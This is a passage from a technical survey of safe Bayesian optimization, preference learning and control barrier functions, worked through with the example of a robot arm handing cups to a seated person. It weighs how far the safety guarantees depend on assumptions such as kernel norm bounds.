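*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) proves that a safety test designed for numerical rewards can fail when applied unchanged to comparisons. The test lets a learner explore only while its total reward provably stays close to that of a trusted baseline. In one case, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner never settles on good choices, even if it is given the baseline's exact utilities.

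One possible fix is to measure utility relative to the seed, a handover at 0.1 metres per second, and require every new handover to be at least as good. Comparisons provide evidence about that. But a single seed then has zero margin above the threshold, so the certified radius around it is zero and the arm cannot try anything else. The arm could start to expand its safe set if it had several seeds and one was clearly better than the rest. It would still have to reject any handover the person likes less than the worst seed, however harmless, and it would accept a fast one the person enjoys, even at 25 newtons.

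In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) extended SafeOpt to any number of safety functions separate from the objective, and tested the result on a quadrotor. They separated the two because performance and safety often conflict. For example, a robot's shortest path may pass too close to an obstacle. The extension, whose theory first circulated in 2016, removes the need for an absolute utility because the safety threshold now applies to a quantity such as force.

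Learning the objective from preferences still creates a difficulty for SafeOpt, which decides what to try next by comparing interval widths. Force intervals are measured in newtons and utility intervals in units that the modeller chose, so a different choice of units could make SafeOpt run a maximizer instead of an expander. That would not make any trial unsafe, but the division of effort between safety and reward would be arbitrary.

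### Two stages with two kinds of feedback

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids that comparison by splitting the work in two. Its algorithm, StageOpt, maximizes a utility f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for each of several safety functions, and models each function with its own Gaussian process.

In the first stage, StageOpt only expands the safe set. It runs the expander with the widest safety interval and updates the certified set, repeating this until all the expanders' intervals are narrower than a tolerance ε or the time for this stage runs out. In the second stage, it searches the certified set for the highest utility. With numerical scores, it follows a standard rule of running the setting with the highest upper bound on utility. With pairwise comparisons, the second stage can instead use an algorithm designed for them.

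This order suits preference learning because the first stage requires no preference feedback. For the handover arm, an engineer could run most of that stage with a dummy hand, to the extent that the dummy resembles a real hand.

**The width of the error bars.** Everything depends on intervals wide enough to contain the true safety function. Sui and colleagues set the multiplier at

β_t = B + σ·√( 2·(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ)) )

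Here σ is the size of the measurement noise, and δ is the allowed probability of failure over the whole run. The term γ corresponds to Γ(T) in the regret bound for comparisons, but it covers the trials so far. B is the *RKHS norm bound*, an assumed upper limit on the function's complexity.

The letters stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is roughly the set of all functions built by adding up scaled copies of the kernel. Each copy is a smooth bump centred on some setting, and the norm measures how much bump it takes to build the function. A single bump of height 0.5 has a norm of 0.5. Suppose instead that a function rises to 0.5 at one setting and drops to −0.5 at a close neighbour, and that the kernel gives the two settings a similarity of 0.9. Building this function takes a bump of height 5 at the first setting and one of −5 at the second, which nearly cancel, and its norm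 is √5, or about 2.2. Sudden changes therefore require a large norm, and a ceiling B on the norm rules out the sharpest ones. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that this ceiling also limits the slope: the function cannot change by more than B times the distance between two settings, if the kernel defines the distance.

Suppose B is 2, σ is 0.5, γ is 5 and δ is 0.01, with the function scaled so that its prior standard deviation is 1. Then β is 4.3. Reducing the failure probability δ to 0.001 raises β only to 4.5, while doubling B, a more cautious assumption about the function, raises it to 6.3. If engineers guess B too low for a real robot, the intervals are too narrow.

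**Theorem 1** covers the first stage. If the seed is safe, the norm and slope limits hold and β follows the formula, then with probability at least 1 − δ every trial satisfies every safety constraint. In addition, StageOpt finishes exploring the reachable safe region, to accuracy ε, within t* trials, where t* is the smallest number satisfying

t* / (β²·γ) ≥ C·(N + 1) / ε²

N is the number of settings in the largest region that safe steps could reach, and C is 8/log(1 + σ⁻²). Both β and γ grow with the number of trials. Even with both held fixed at the values above, 10 reachable speeds and a tolerance of 0.5 give a limit of about 20,000 trials. The theorem guarantees that the stage ends, but this limit is a worst case, not an estimate of how long a person would have to sit in the chair. In simulations on grids of 625 settings, Sui and colleagues capped the first stage at 80 trials, and StageOpt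 usually found the reachable region quickly.

The safety half of the proof is short. Suppose that StageOpt certifies a setting x because of a setting z that it has already certified. Then

h ≤ ℓ(z) − L·d(z, x) ≤ g(z) − L·d(z, x) ≤ g(x)

where d is the distance between the settings. The first inequality is the condition for admitting x. The second holds because the true value g(z) is no lower than its lower bound, which is true of all settings and all trials at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The third is the slope limit. In the handover example, with z at 0.3 and x at 0.45, the chain is 0 ≤ 8 − 6 = 2 ≤ g(0.45). Since the seed is safe and each new setting inherits its safety from an earlier one, every certified setting is safe.

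The safety guarantee holds even when the objective is unknown, because this argument does not use the utility f. Every trial would still come from the certified set if the robot misread the person's answers, or if the person answered at random or changed their mind halfway through.

The safety guarantee still holds with preferences, but only under certain conditions. Both handovers in a comparison must come from the certified set. The safety reading must be a number that does not depend on what the person likes, which is why Sui and colleagues keep numerical safety feedback in their preference version. The preference and safety models must also stay separate. The extension by Berkenkamp and colleagues allows a joint model, in which performance data can make the safety estimate more precise. This can reduce the number of trials needed when performance is measured, but with preferences, a person's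 mistaken answers could narrow the error bars on force.

A change in the person can also break the guarantee if it changes the contact force, because StageOpt assumes that the safety function stays the same. For example, if the person starts reaching out to meet the cup, the force changes at every speed and the old measurements no longer describe it. Coming to prefer faster handovers, without any change in how the person moves, would change only f.

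**Theorem 2** covers the second stage and is much less robust. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, StageOpt finds a setting whose utility is within ζ of the best in the explored safe region after Y trials, where Y is the smallest number satisfying

(4√2/√Y) · ( B·√γ + σ·√( 2γ·(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)) ) ) ≤ ζ

Now B and σ describe the utility function and the noise in its scores. With the same illustrative values and ζ = 0.5, Y is about 12,000, again a worst case. The theorem assumes that each trial returns the utility plus noise. A comparison returns only a yes or no whose probability depends on two utilities, so the formula for β does not apply. For the preference version, Sui and colleagues give only the steps of the algorithm and do not prove that it finds the favourite.

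The missing theorem may not be hard to prove. Kayal and colleagues proved their preference regret bound for a fixed range of settings with no safety constraint, and StageOpt has a fixed certified set when its first stage ends. An algorithm like theirs, confined to that set, should find a speed that is liked almost as much as the favourite among the certified speeds. The probability that either guarantee fails would be at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Such a result would not limit how unpleasant the first stage is.

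### Ten weeks of spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues tested the preference version on a tetraplegic patient with an implanted array of 32 electrodes. Stimulation can help such patients grip, but a bad pattern is often painful and can set back rehabilitation. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, while the clinical team searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. The study ran for 10 weeks and 564 trials.

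StageOpt did not select any unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, a curve fitted to the measured utilities rose above the utility of the physician's best choice. Both trial counts are far below the worst-case limits in the theorems, but far above the 20 or 30 trials per person in the exoskeleton studies.

The study is good evidence that the method is practical, because one person completed hundreds of trials, the algorithm kept producing patterns that the clinicians accepted, and the utility estimates became good enough to act on. It is weak evidence for the probability in Theorem 1, because that probability refers to whole runs and this was one run. A method that failed in half of all runs would still have a 50% chance of completing a single run without failure. The 564 trials are not independent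 tests either, since they share one patient, one seed set and one model.

The comparison with the physician is also hard to interpret because the patient practised a grip for 10 weeks, which might have improved it under any stimulation. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's condition and responses do not improve over time. A control arm, or regular returns to the physician's pattern throughout the study, could have separated the effects of the algorithm and practice.

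### The cost of exploring everywhere

Until a robot knows what people want, it can't know which safe settings it will need. StageOpt deals with this by expanding the safe set in every direction before it looks for the best setting. SafeOpt combines the two tasks, but Turchetta and colleagues show that it also ends up exploring the entire safe set. In one of their illustrations, StageOpt keeps running trials close to the safety limit even though the best setting is already certified as safe. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025), a paper on tuning controllers that plan ahead with a model, makes the same criticism.

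When the robot explores near the limit, the person in the chair has to take cups at close to 20 newtons. Each of those handovers is safe by the agreed definition, but the person may dislike most of them and may have shown in the first few comparisons that they prefer slow ones. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) notes that exploring the safe set first and optimizing afterwards can already lead to high regret.

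Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, derived the first bound showing that the average regret in this kind of problem can shrink towards zero. Their method also has two phases, but the first only runs settings chosen at random from the seed set. It relies on the Gaussian process to extend those measurements to untried settings, so it doesn't run trials at the edge of the certified set just to expand it. The first phase has to last long enough for the best setting to enter the certified set, and regret grows with every trial until then. The bound requires numerical rewards.

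Extra knowledge about the constraint can also help. The 2024 monotonicity paper assumes that safety is known to change in one direction as a certain variable increases. On the arm, for example, contact force might always rise with speed. Any speed slower than a safe one would then also be safe, and the robot would only have to find the limit. The paper's algorithm drops settings that cannot be the best as it expands the safe set, and its average regret also shrinks towards zero.

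A more general remedy is to use the objective to determine which parts of the safe set matter. In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues presented GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which wraps around any learner that ignores safety. It keeps two estimates of the safe set. The pessimistic estimate contains the settings that the lower bounds certify as safe, and the optimistic estimate contains every setting that the upper bounds have not yet ruled out. The learner may propose any setting in the optimistic set.

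Suppose that the certified speeds end at 0.5 metres per second and the optimistic ones at 0.7.

- If the preference learner proposes 0.35, the arm runs it at once.
- If the learner proposes 0.65, the arm first runs certified speeds whose force readings are informative about 0.65. It continues until 0.65 either becomes certified or drops out of the optimistic set, in which case the learner has to propose something else.
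- If the learner never proposes anything above 0.4, the arm never investigates fast handovers.

GoOSE keeps the worst-case guarantees of the earlier methods, and in the experiments by Turchetta and colleagues it needed far fewer trials.

With a goal-directed method, an uncertain objective harms efficiency but not safety. If a few careless answers lead the learner to predict confidently that the person would love 0.65 metres per second, the arm might spend a dozen trials near the edge of its certified range to find out whether that speed is safe. If a later comparison then shows that the person dislikes that speed, those trials were wasted, but they all came from the pessimistic set. A learner whose estimate of the person's preferences changed often could waste many trials this way and end up exploring nearly everything.

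GoOSE checks one proposal at a time, while a preference learner needs two handovers to compare. The EUBO rule reduces this problem because one of the two handovers it picks is usually an earlier favourite already certified as safe. GoOSE's regret guarantee holds only if the learner inside it also has a regret guarantee, so with comparisons it would depend on a regret bound for learning from preferences.

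### Proofs of safety and preference learning together

*Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) infers the objective from people's comparisons and measures the constraint directly, which suits the handover arm. But its algorithm starts with no data and measures the constraint only as it tries each pair, so it has no guarantee that the first pair satisfies the constraint. This is harmless with advertisements, because a design that breaks a rule can be discarded. A robot would also need a seed set and a certified region.

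Two papers from late 2026 prove results that combine a form of safety with a form of preference learning. Deb and colleagues define safety relative to a trusted baseline. They score each option by its probability of beating the best one available. The best option therefore scores 0.5, and one whose utility is lower by 1 scores 0.27 under the logit model. Because the score depends only on differences in utility, comparisons are enough to estimate it. The safety constraint requires the running total of scores to stay above 1 − α times the baseline's total.

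The algorithm runs the most informative pair of promising options if it can prove that the total will stay high enough. Otherwise it pairs the baseline with an informative partner, since comparing the baseline with itself would be safe but give a random answer. With high probability the constraint holds at every round, and the extra regret due to caution eventually stops growing. In simulations with α = 0.05, the average score of the unconstrained version fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The constrained version never fell below 99%, but it had 39% more regret. To get these results, Deb and colleagues shrank the confidence widths to values that the theorem does not cover.

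This constraint protects against disappointing service, which is a reasonable aim for search results or chatbots, but it would not protect the seated person from injury. Each pair gets the score of its better option, so a gentle handover followed by a violent one would pass. Because the constraint applies to a running total, good early rounds can also offset bad later ones.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to physical safety in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tune a whole policy and prove that, with high probability, every policy used during training satisfies the constraints, including the slightly altered policies run only to collect feedback. They also prove, under further assumptions about the policies and constraints, that the final policy is close to the best permitted one.

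Comparisons alone were not enough for this. People must also judge whether single trials are acceptable. The method uses those absolute judgements to estimate how far the current policy is from each limit, and subtracts an error bar. It then maximizes

estimated reward + η × (sum of the logarithms of the distances to the limits)

where η is a small positive number. As a distance approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The method also restricts each update so that no distance shrinks by more than half.

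In the simulated tests, none of the safe method's policies broke a constraint. A comparison method was designed to satisfy the constraints only on average. In a small artificial problem, about two thirds of its policies broke them, though it reached a higher reward. In a second test, on a language model, the safe method raised a helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the comparison method raised it to 2.94.

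The method needs too many human answers to be practical for an arm that hands cups to one person. The number of answers grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the accuracy of the final result, so for ε = 0.1 it is in the hundreds of millions before any constant factors. Even the less demanding version of the small artificial problem, with 6 states and 3 actions, used some 40 million simulated judgements. The absolute judgements account for the leading part of this growth. The method divides by the distance to the limit, so a small error in that distance matters more as the policy nears the limit. The constraint also applies only to each policy's average, not to any single handover.

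## Do the assumptions of safe Bayesian optimization hold on real robots?

The safety proofs of SafeOpt and StageOpt don't depend on the person's preferences, but they require error bars wide enough to contain the true force curve. That width depends heavily on the RKHS norm bound B, an assumed upper limit on the curve's complexity. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that engineers cannot derive B from what they normally know about a machine, and that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proven width with an unproven one. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, restate the criticism for control engineers and conclude that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on B.

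### How a wrong guess certifies an unproven speed

To see what a wrong B does, measure the handover's force margin in units of 10 newtons. Suppose the noise is 0.1 (1 newton), the information gain γ is 5 and the allowed probability of failure δ is 0.05. If the engineers assume a norm of 2, the formula for the multiplier gives

β = 2 + 0.1·√( 2·(5 + 1 + log 20) ) ≈ 2.4

The guess about B contributes 2 to the multiplier of 2.4, while the noise, the information gain and the failure probability together add only 0.4. If the curve's true norm is 4, the proof requires a multiplier of about 4.4. Suppose the model estimates a margin of 3 newtons at 0.6 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1 newton. Some versions of SafeOpt popular in robotics certify a speed directly from its lower bound. A multiplier of 2.4 gives a lower bound of 0.6 newtons, which allows the arm to try the speed, but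 a multiplier of 4.4 gives −1.4 newtons, which rules it out. With the smaller multiplier, the algorithm certifies every speed whose estimated margin is between 2.4 and 4.4 standard deviations without a proof that it is safe, though some of those speeds may be harmless.

Mathematicians understand the norm well, but their descriptions of it do not help an engineer choose B. Some formulas compute the norm from the function's exact values, which nobody knows before the trials. An engineer who knows the arm's stiffness can argue for a limit on how quickly the force rises with speed, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which such knowledge yields a number for B. Trial and error does not solve the problem, because the trials used to find a good B would themselves have to be safe.

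Most practitioners don't check whether the assumptions hold. Stenger and colleagues' 2026 review of a decade of controller tuning reports that most applications fix β at a constant such as 2 or 3. In the example above, a multiplier of 2 would be valid only for curves with a norm below about 1.6. The review lists successful uses of safe Bayesian optimization on quadrotors, rotary drives and a legged robot, and says that a fixed multiplier may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Those successes suggest that caution often works, but they don't support the stated probability of failure.

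### What happens in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a fixed multiplier fails. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With the multiplier β fixed at 2, the error bars missed part of the true function in 27% of the data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Where they set B explicitly, they computed the multiplier from the data with a modern formula and allowed a 1% chance of failure. The last row shows LoSBO, their own alternative, which does not use B for safety.

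| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

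Performance here is the share of the distance between the safety limit and the best possible value. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is just within the permitted 1%, but this average is misleading because a robot arm has one force curve, and the engineers don't know whether it resembles an easy function or the one on which 13% of runs failed.

The table also shows why setting B very high doesn't solve the problem. With a norm bound of 20, the multiplier in the handover example would be about 20.4, so the arm could use a new speed only if its estimated margin exceeded 20 standard deviations. In the simulations, doubling the correct bound left more than two thirds of the runs stuck at the start, and even the correct bound left almost a third stuck. To choose a conservative B, an engineer would still have to know which values are large for this particular curve, which is the original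 problem.

### Using a slope limit instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It needs a limit L on how steeply the margin can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a trial at speed z gives a reading y, it certifies every speed x for which

y − E − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0

where d is the distance between the two speeds. Suppose that the reading at 0.3 metres per second is a margin of 9 newtons, that the noise never exceeds 1 newton, and that L is 40 newtons per metre per second. The true margin at 0.3 is then at least 8 newtons, which certifies speeds up to 0.5. The proof takes one line, and the result is categorical: if both limits hold and the seed is safe, no trial ever violates the constraint.

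The Gaussian process still decides which certified speed to try next. Its kernel and multiplier can be badly wrong without affecting safety, so engineers can tune them freely. LoSBO keeps the slope limit that the original SafeOpt assumed, but replaces the norm bound with a firm limit on the noise. It loses SafeOpt's proof that exploration will find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they did not see this in their tests.

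LoSBO had zero violations in the table, but those tests never gave it a wrong slope limit, because the experimenters computed each function's steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%. On a real arm, someone has to supply the limit. If it is set at 40 but the true slope is 60, a margin of 8 newtons at 0.3 metres per second could fall to −4 at 0.5, a speed that LoSBO would have certified. Stenger and colleagues call finding an upper limit on the slope "not trivial" and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Estimating it from trials on the robot is circular, as before, since those trials must already be safe. Still, engineers can discuss a slope in newtons per metre per second, check it on a dummy hand and deliberately overestimate it. A 2024 study also used LoSBO to tune steering controllers for cars.

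For handovers, the noise limit E needs as much care as the slope. Readings vary because the sensor is imperfect and the person holds their hand differently each time. If readings at one speed can differ from the true average by 6 newtons, E must be at least 6, and the reading of 9 then certifies speeds only up to 0.375.

The theorem's guarantee covers the underlying margin at each speed, without the noise. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a reading near the limit can therefore look like a violation even when the setting is formally safe, and they suggest doubling E to prevent such false alarms. When the variation comes from the person's hand, however, the alarm is real because the force did exceed 20 newtons on that occasion. Doubling E keeps every newly certified speed far enough from the limit that each individual reading stays within it, so it is the right choice for the seated person,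 even though it slows exploration.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers respond by keeping B and trying to measure it. But finite data can, in general, only underestimate the norm, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026). Two force curves can agree at every speed tested on the arm, while one of them has a sharp spike between those speeds. The data fit both curves, so any method that reports an upper limit on the norm must add an assumption that rules out the spike.

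*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) uses random functions to check a prediction of the unknown function's norm. A small neural network makes the prediction from the norm of the Gaussian process's current estimate and how densely the trials cover the range. The algorithm then generates many random curves that pass through the measurements, up to noise, and calculates their norms. It accepts the prediction if the predicted value exceeds the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. With few measurements, the random curves vary widely and the required value is high. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.7 after 5 measurements, 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50.

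The estimate is valid, with a chosen probability, if the random curves are on average at least as complex as the true one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the generator's limits are too tight. A robot whose force curve rises suddenly is in this position when it starts learning. They left a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to later work. PACSBO explored for 15 trials without a failure on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep upright.

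A year later, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) added the proof of safety and replaced the average with a value near the top of the range. The method takes the norms of 1,000 random curves and discards a limited number of the largest. It then uses the largest remaining norm or the network's prediction, whichever is higher. It underestimated the norm for two of 200 artificial functions, and it tuned a real Furuta pendulum for 30 trials without a violation.

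The theorem guarantees a safe run with probability (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ here is the permitted chance of underestimating the norm. The experiments use γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives about 89%, and that figure itself holds with only 99% confidence. A person receiving cups from the robot would probably want better odds. Engineers could choose stricter values, but exploration would be slower.

The more important condition is that the true curve's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the unknown function. Their 200 test functions came from a generator much like the one inside the algorithm, so the low error rate doesn't show how often the assumption holds for real machines. The method still relies on a guess, but the guess is now about what kinds of curve occur in reality instead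 of about one number. This is an improvement because the estimate responds to data.

The sampling-based method of Wenzel and colleagues has a firmer mathematical basis. It fits smooth curves through finer and finer grids of measurements. The norm of the fitted curve rises with each refinement and levels off at a rate that approximation theory predicts, so the algorithm can extrapolate to the value it would reach on an infinitely fine grid. A second version estimates an upper limit on the norm. For the function sin(2πx) with one of the test kernels, the true norm was 4.49880, the first estimate 4.49859 and the supposed upper limit 4.49873. Both results are very close, but the supposed upper limit is below the true norm, so extrapolating from a finite grid still gives only an estimate.

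The method is also unsuitable for direct use on the arm. It needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid of settings, with up to 513 points in the one-dimensional tests and 6,561 in the two-dimensional ones. Every setting must also be safe to try, in which case engineers would not need safe exploration. The method doesn't cover the infinitely smooth Gaussian kernel. Engineers could more plausibly use it to estimate the norm in a detailed simulation of the handover, and then assume that the real force curve is no more complex than the simulated one.

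### Noise that doesn't behave

The usual formula for the multiplier assumes that very large noise values are extremely rare and that the same noise limit applies at every setting. Force readings may break both assumptions, because an awkward grip can occasionally produce an extreme value and a fast handover can vary more than a slow one. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) let the engineer supply any noise model that a computer can sample from. Before each update, the algorithm draws a set of noise values, called scenarios, from this model and uses the largest as its noise limit. With one measured quantity and the paper's settings, it needs 71 scenarios for the first trial and 171 for the 200th, which takes very little computing.

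In a synthetic example where the noise often took extreme values and grew with the setting, the standard method ran an unsafe trial and the new method did not. In a simulation of a Franka robot arm, the new method tuned two controller settings over 200 trials without violating the constraint. It still needs a realistic noise model and a known norm, which was set to 1 in the experiments.

The theorem limits the chance of underestimating the noise to 10% for each trial, not for the whole run. With the numbers of scenarios above, the chance is about 1% per trial if the noise model is right, but over 50 independent trials the chance of at least one underestimate is roughly one in three. A single underestimate may do no harm, because the error bars depend on the combined size of all the noise limits.

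### Kernels, drift, dimensions and seeds

Even a correct norm bound protects the person only if the kernel is right, because the norm is defined by the kernel. The most important choice is the length scale, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose the arm has run one trial at 0.3 metres per second. With a squared-exponential kernel, a length scale of 0.1 and the noise level used above, the error bar at 0.5 metres per second is still 99% of its original size. With a length scale of 0.4, the same trial shrinks it to 48%.

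Fiedler and colleagues found that SafeOpt violated the constraint when they gave it a length scale four times too long. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made little difference to performance. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study that traced violations to wrong model settings of this kind, and note that many later studies fixed the settings in advance. Fixing them prevents a few early readings from shifting the settings to unsafe values, but it is often unclear which settings suit an unknown function. In some cases a wrong length scale excludes the true function from those the model allows, and then no finite bound B is large enough.

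As a robot's motors wear and its joints loosen, old force readings stop describing it accurately. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap of all its past intervals, so its bounds never widen as the data ages, and a speed it has certified as safe stays certified even after the robot changes. Researchers handle this drift either by building an assumed rate of change into the model or by discarding old data, at regular intervals or when a change becomes apparent. Stenger and colleagues describe a quadcopter that combined discarding old data with safe optimization. Modeling the drift requires a reliable estimate of how fast the hardware changes. Discarding old data doesn't, but the method may detect a change only from a bad reading, which during a handover measures the force on a person's hand.

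The handover example has one parameter, whereas the experiment by Kupcsik and colleagues had seven. Algorithms like SafeOpt check a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. With only ten values for each of seven parameters, the grid has ten million points. LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO, avoids the grid by searching inside the ball of certified settings around each past trial. The norm-estimating method of Tokmak and colleagues works on small cubes around past trials, and in simulation it safely adjusted up to eight parameters.

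These changes solve the computing problem, but each trial still certifies only a small part of a high-dimensional space as safe. If every setting runs from 0 to 1 and a trial certifies everything within a distance of 0.2, it covers up to 40% of the range with one setting but at most 0.006% of the space with seven. Safe exploration in many dimensions therefore stays close to where it began unless the engineers know much more about the constraint.

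This makes the seed set more important, and every method in this section takes it as given. SafeOpt and LoSBO both define the seed as safe and never remove a setting from the certified set, so a bad reading at the seed would not stop them from choosing it again. Fiedler and colleagues used the true function to pick each seed in their simulations. A robotics team has to rely on a simulator, a dummy or an older controller, and an error there undermines the first step of the proof.

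### Why better reward learning does not help

All these weaknesses are in the model of the constraint. Even if the robot knew the seated person's preferences perfectly, the multiplier in the first example would still be 2.4 instead of the 4.4 the proof requires, the length scale could still be too long, and the motors would still wear. More comparisons, better questions or a more accurate model of human choice would improve the final speed but wouldn't make the force limit more reliable. A comparison improves safety only through the two force readings that come with it.

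The reward starts to matter for safety once an assumption has failed. Suppose the algorithm wrongly certifies 0.6 metres per second as safe. If the user likes gentle handovers and the algorithm tests only speeds that might be worth using, the arm may never move that fast, and the mistake may never be exposed. But the arm would go straight to that speed for a user who likes fast handovers, or if the algorithm had misinterpreted a few answers. A clean safety record with one user is therefore weak evidence that the constraint model is sound for the next.

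## Can a control barrier function protect the robot whatever reward it pursues?

A control barrier function can keep a robot safe under any learned reward, because the safety check uses only the robot's state and its next command. The check runs many times a second during a handover and relies on a model of how the arm moves, whereas safe Bayesian optimization approves the whole handover in advance, using a force curve estimated from earlier trials. The barrier function's protection is therefore limited by the quality of the model, the motors and the sensors. It can also weaken if people's preferences set the safety check's parameters.

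### The barrier condition and the filter

Suppose the gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from the person's face. Let h be the distance from the gripper to the face minus 10 centimetres. The safe set consists of every state where h is at least 0.

The simplest rule would forbid any movement towards the face once h reaches 0. It resembles a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which states that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h is not falling at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace how later researchers extended this condition from the boundary to the whole set. In its most common form, the modern condition is

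dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive rate. The distance to spare may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. The function h is a *control barrier function* if at least one available command meets this condition in every state.

Suppose the gripper is 40 centimetres from the face, which leaves 30 centimetres to spare, and α is 2 per second. If the face stays still, the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 30 = 60 centimetres per second. With 10 centimetres to spare, the cap is 20 centimetres per second, and at the limit it is 0. An arm that always moved at the cap would have about 4 centimetres to spare after one second and about half a centimetre after two, but it would never reach the limit.

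A *safety filter* applies the condition to whatever command the learned policy proposes. It solves a small optimization problem at each step:

minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the proposed one. If the policy proposes 0.5 metres per second straight towards the face, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If it proposes 1 metre per second, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6. If it proposes 0.8 towards the face and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the face to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

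Ames and colleagues present the main theorem. If h is a valid barrier function whose slope is not zero at the boundary, any controller that meets the condition and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the robot in the safe set. For a constant rate α, this follows because the condition implies that h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative if the robot starts in the safe set.

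The same condition also brings the robot back after a small error. If a jolt pushes the gripper 5 centimetres past the limit, h is −0.05, and the arm must then retreat at 0.1 metres per second or faster. Ames and colleagues also state that, conversely, if any controller can keep the robot inside a bounded safe set, h is a barrier function for some choice of α, which may be a curve instead of a constant rate. The method therefore doesn't exclude any bounded safe set that another controller could maintain.

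### Why the reward drops out

The learned reward affects only the proposed command, and the theorem holds for every proposal. With 0.3 metres to spare, the speed cap is still 0.6 metres per second, however badly the robot has misjudged what the person likes. StageOpt's safety proof doesn't use the utility either, but it allows a small probability of failure, whereas a barrier function guarantees safety with certainty if its assumptions hold.

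*Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) tested a filter on a multirotor while a human operator deliberately tried to fly it into a tree trunk and then into a spruce, which is a harsher test than a badly learned reward. The filter, running 20 times a second, slowed the multirotor and steered it away both times. Such a filter also changes which actions a robot experiences, which affects what it learns but not whether h stays positive.

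The guarantee covers only the danger that h describes. Keeping the gripper away from the face doesn't limit the force of the cup on the hand, and a handover needs contact with the hand. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, notes that strategies based only on avoiding contact are of limited use when the task requires contact. *Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) allows contact during the handover and derives a maximum speed towards the person from an industrial safety standard, using the mass of the robot and of the body part it might hit. A barrier filter could enforce such a speed limit, but this would keep the force below 20 newtons only if the engineers had correctly converted the force limit into a speed limit. The unknowns that made the force limit hard to certify with safe Bayesian optimization also affect that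 conversion.

### What the guarantee needs

The filter predicts dh/dt from a model of the robot, so errors in the model can make an unsafe command look safe. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a Segway with a limit on how far and how fast it could tip. They changed its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the filter, and the Segway left the safe set. They then trained a neural network on ten simulated runs to predict the error in dh/dt, and the corrected filter kept the Segway within its limits. On a physical Segway, data from three runs was enough to improve safety. But those three runs used the uncorrected filter, on a task where the Segway had already broken its limit under that filter. The method corrects the filter between trials, so it doesn't protect the robot during the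 early ones.

The handover example assumed that the arm can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it takes 0.15 seconds to react and then slows by at most 2.5 m/s². *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses these values for an industrial arm. From 1 metre per second, the arm travels 15 centimetres before it starts braking and another 20 before it stops. With 30 centimetres to spare, h is still positive, but the arm can no longer avoid a violation. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier function for an arm like this.

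One remedy is a condition that includes acceleration:

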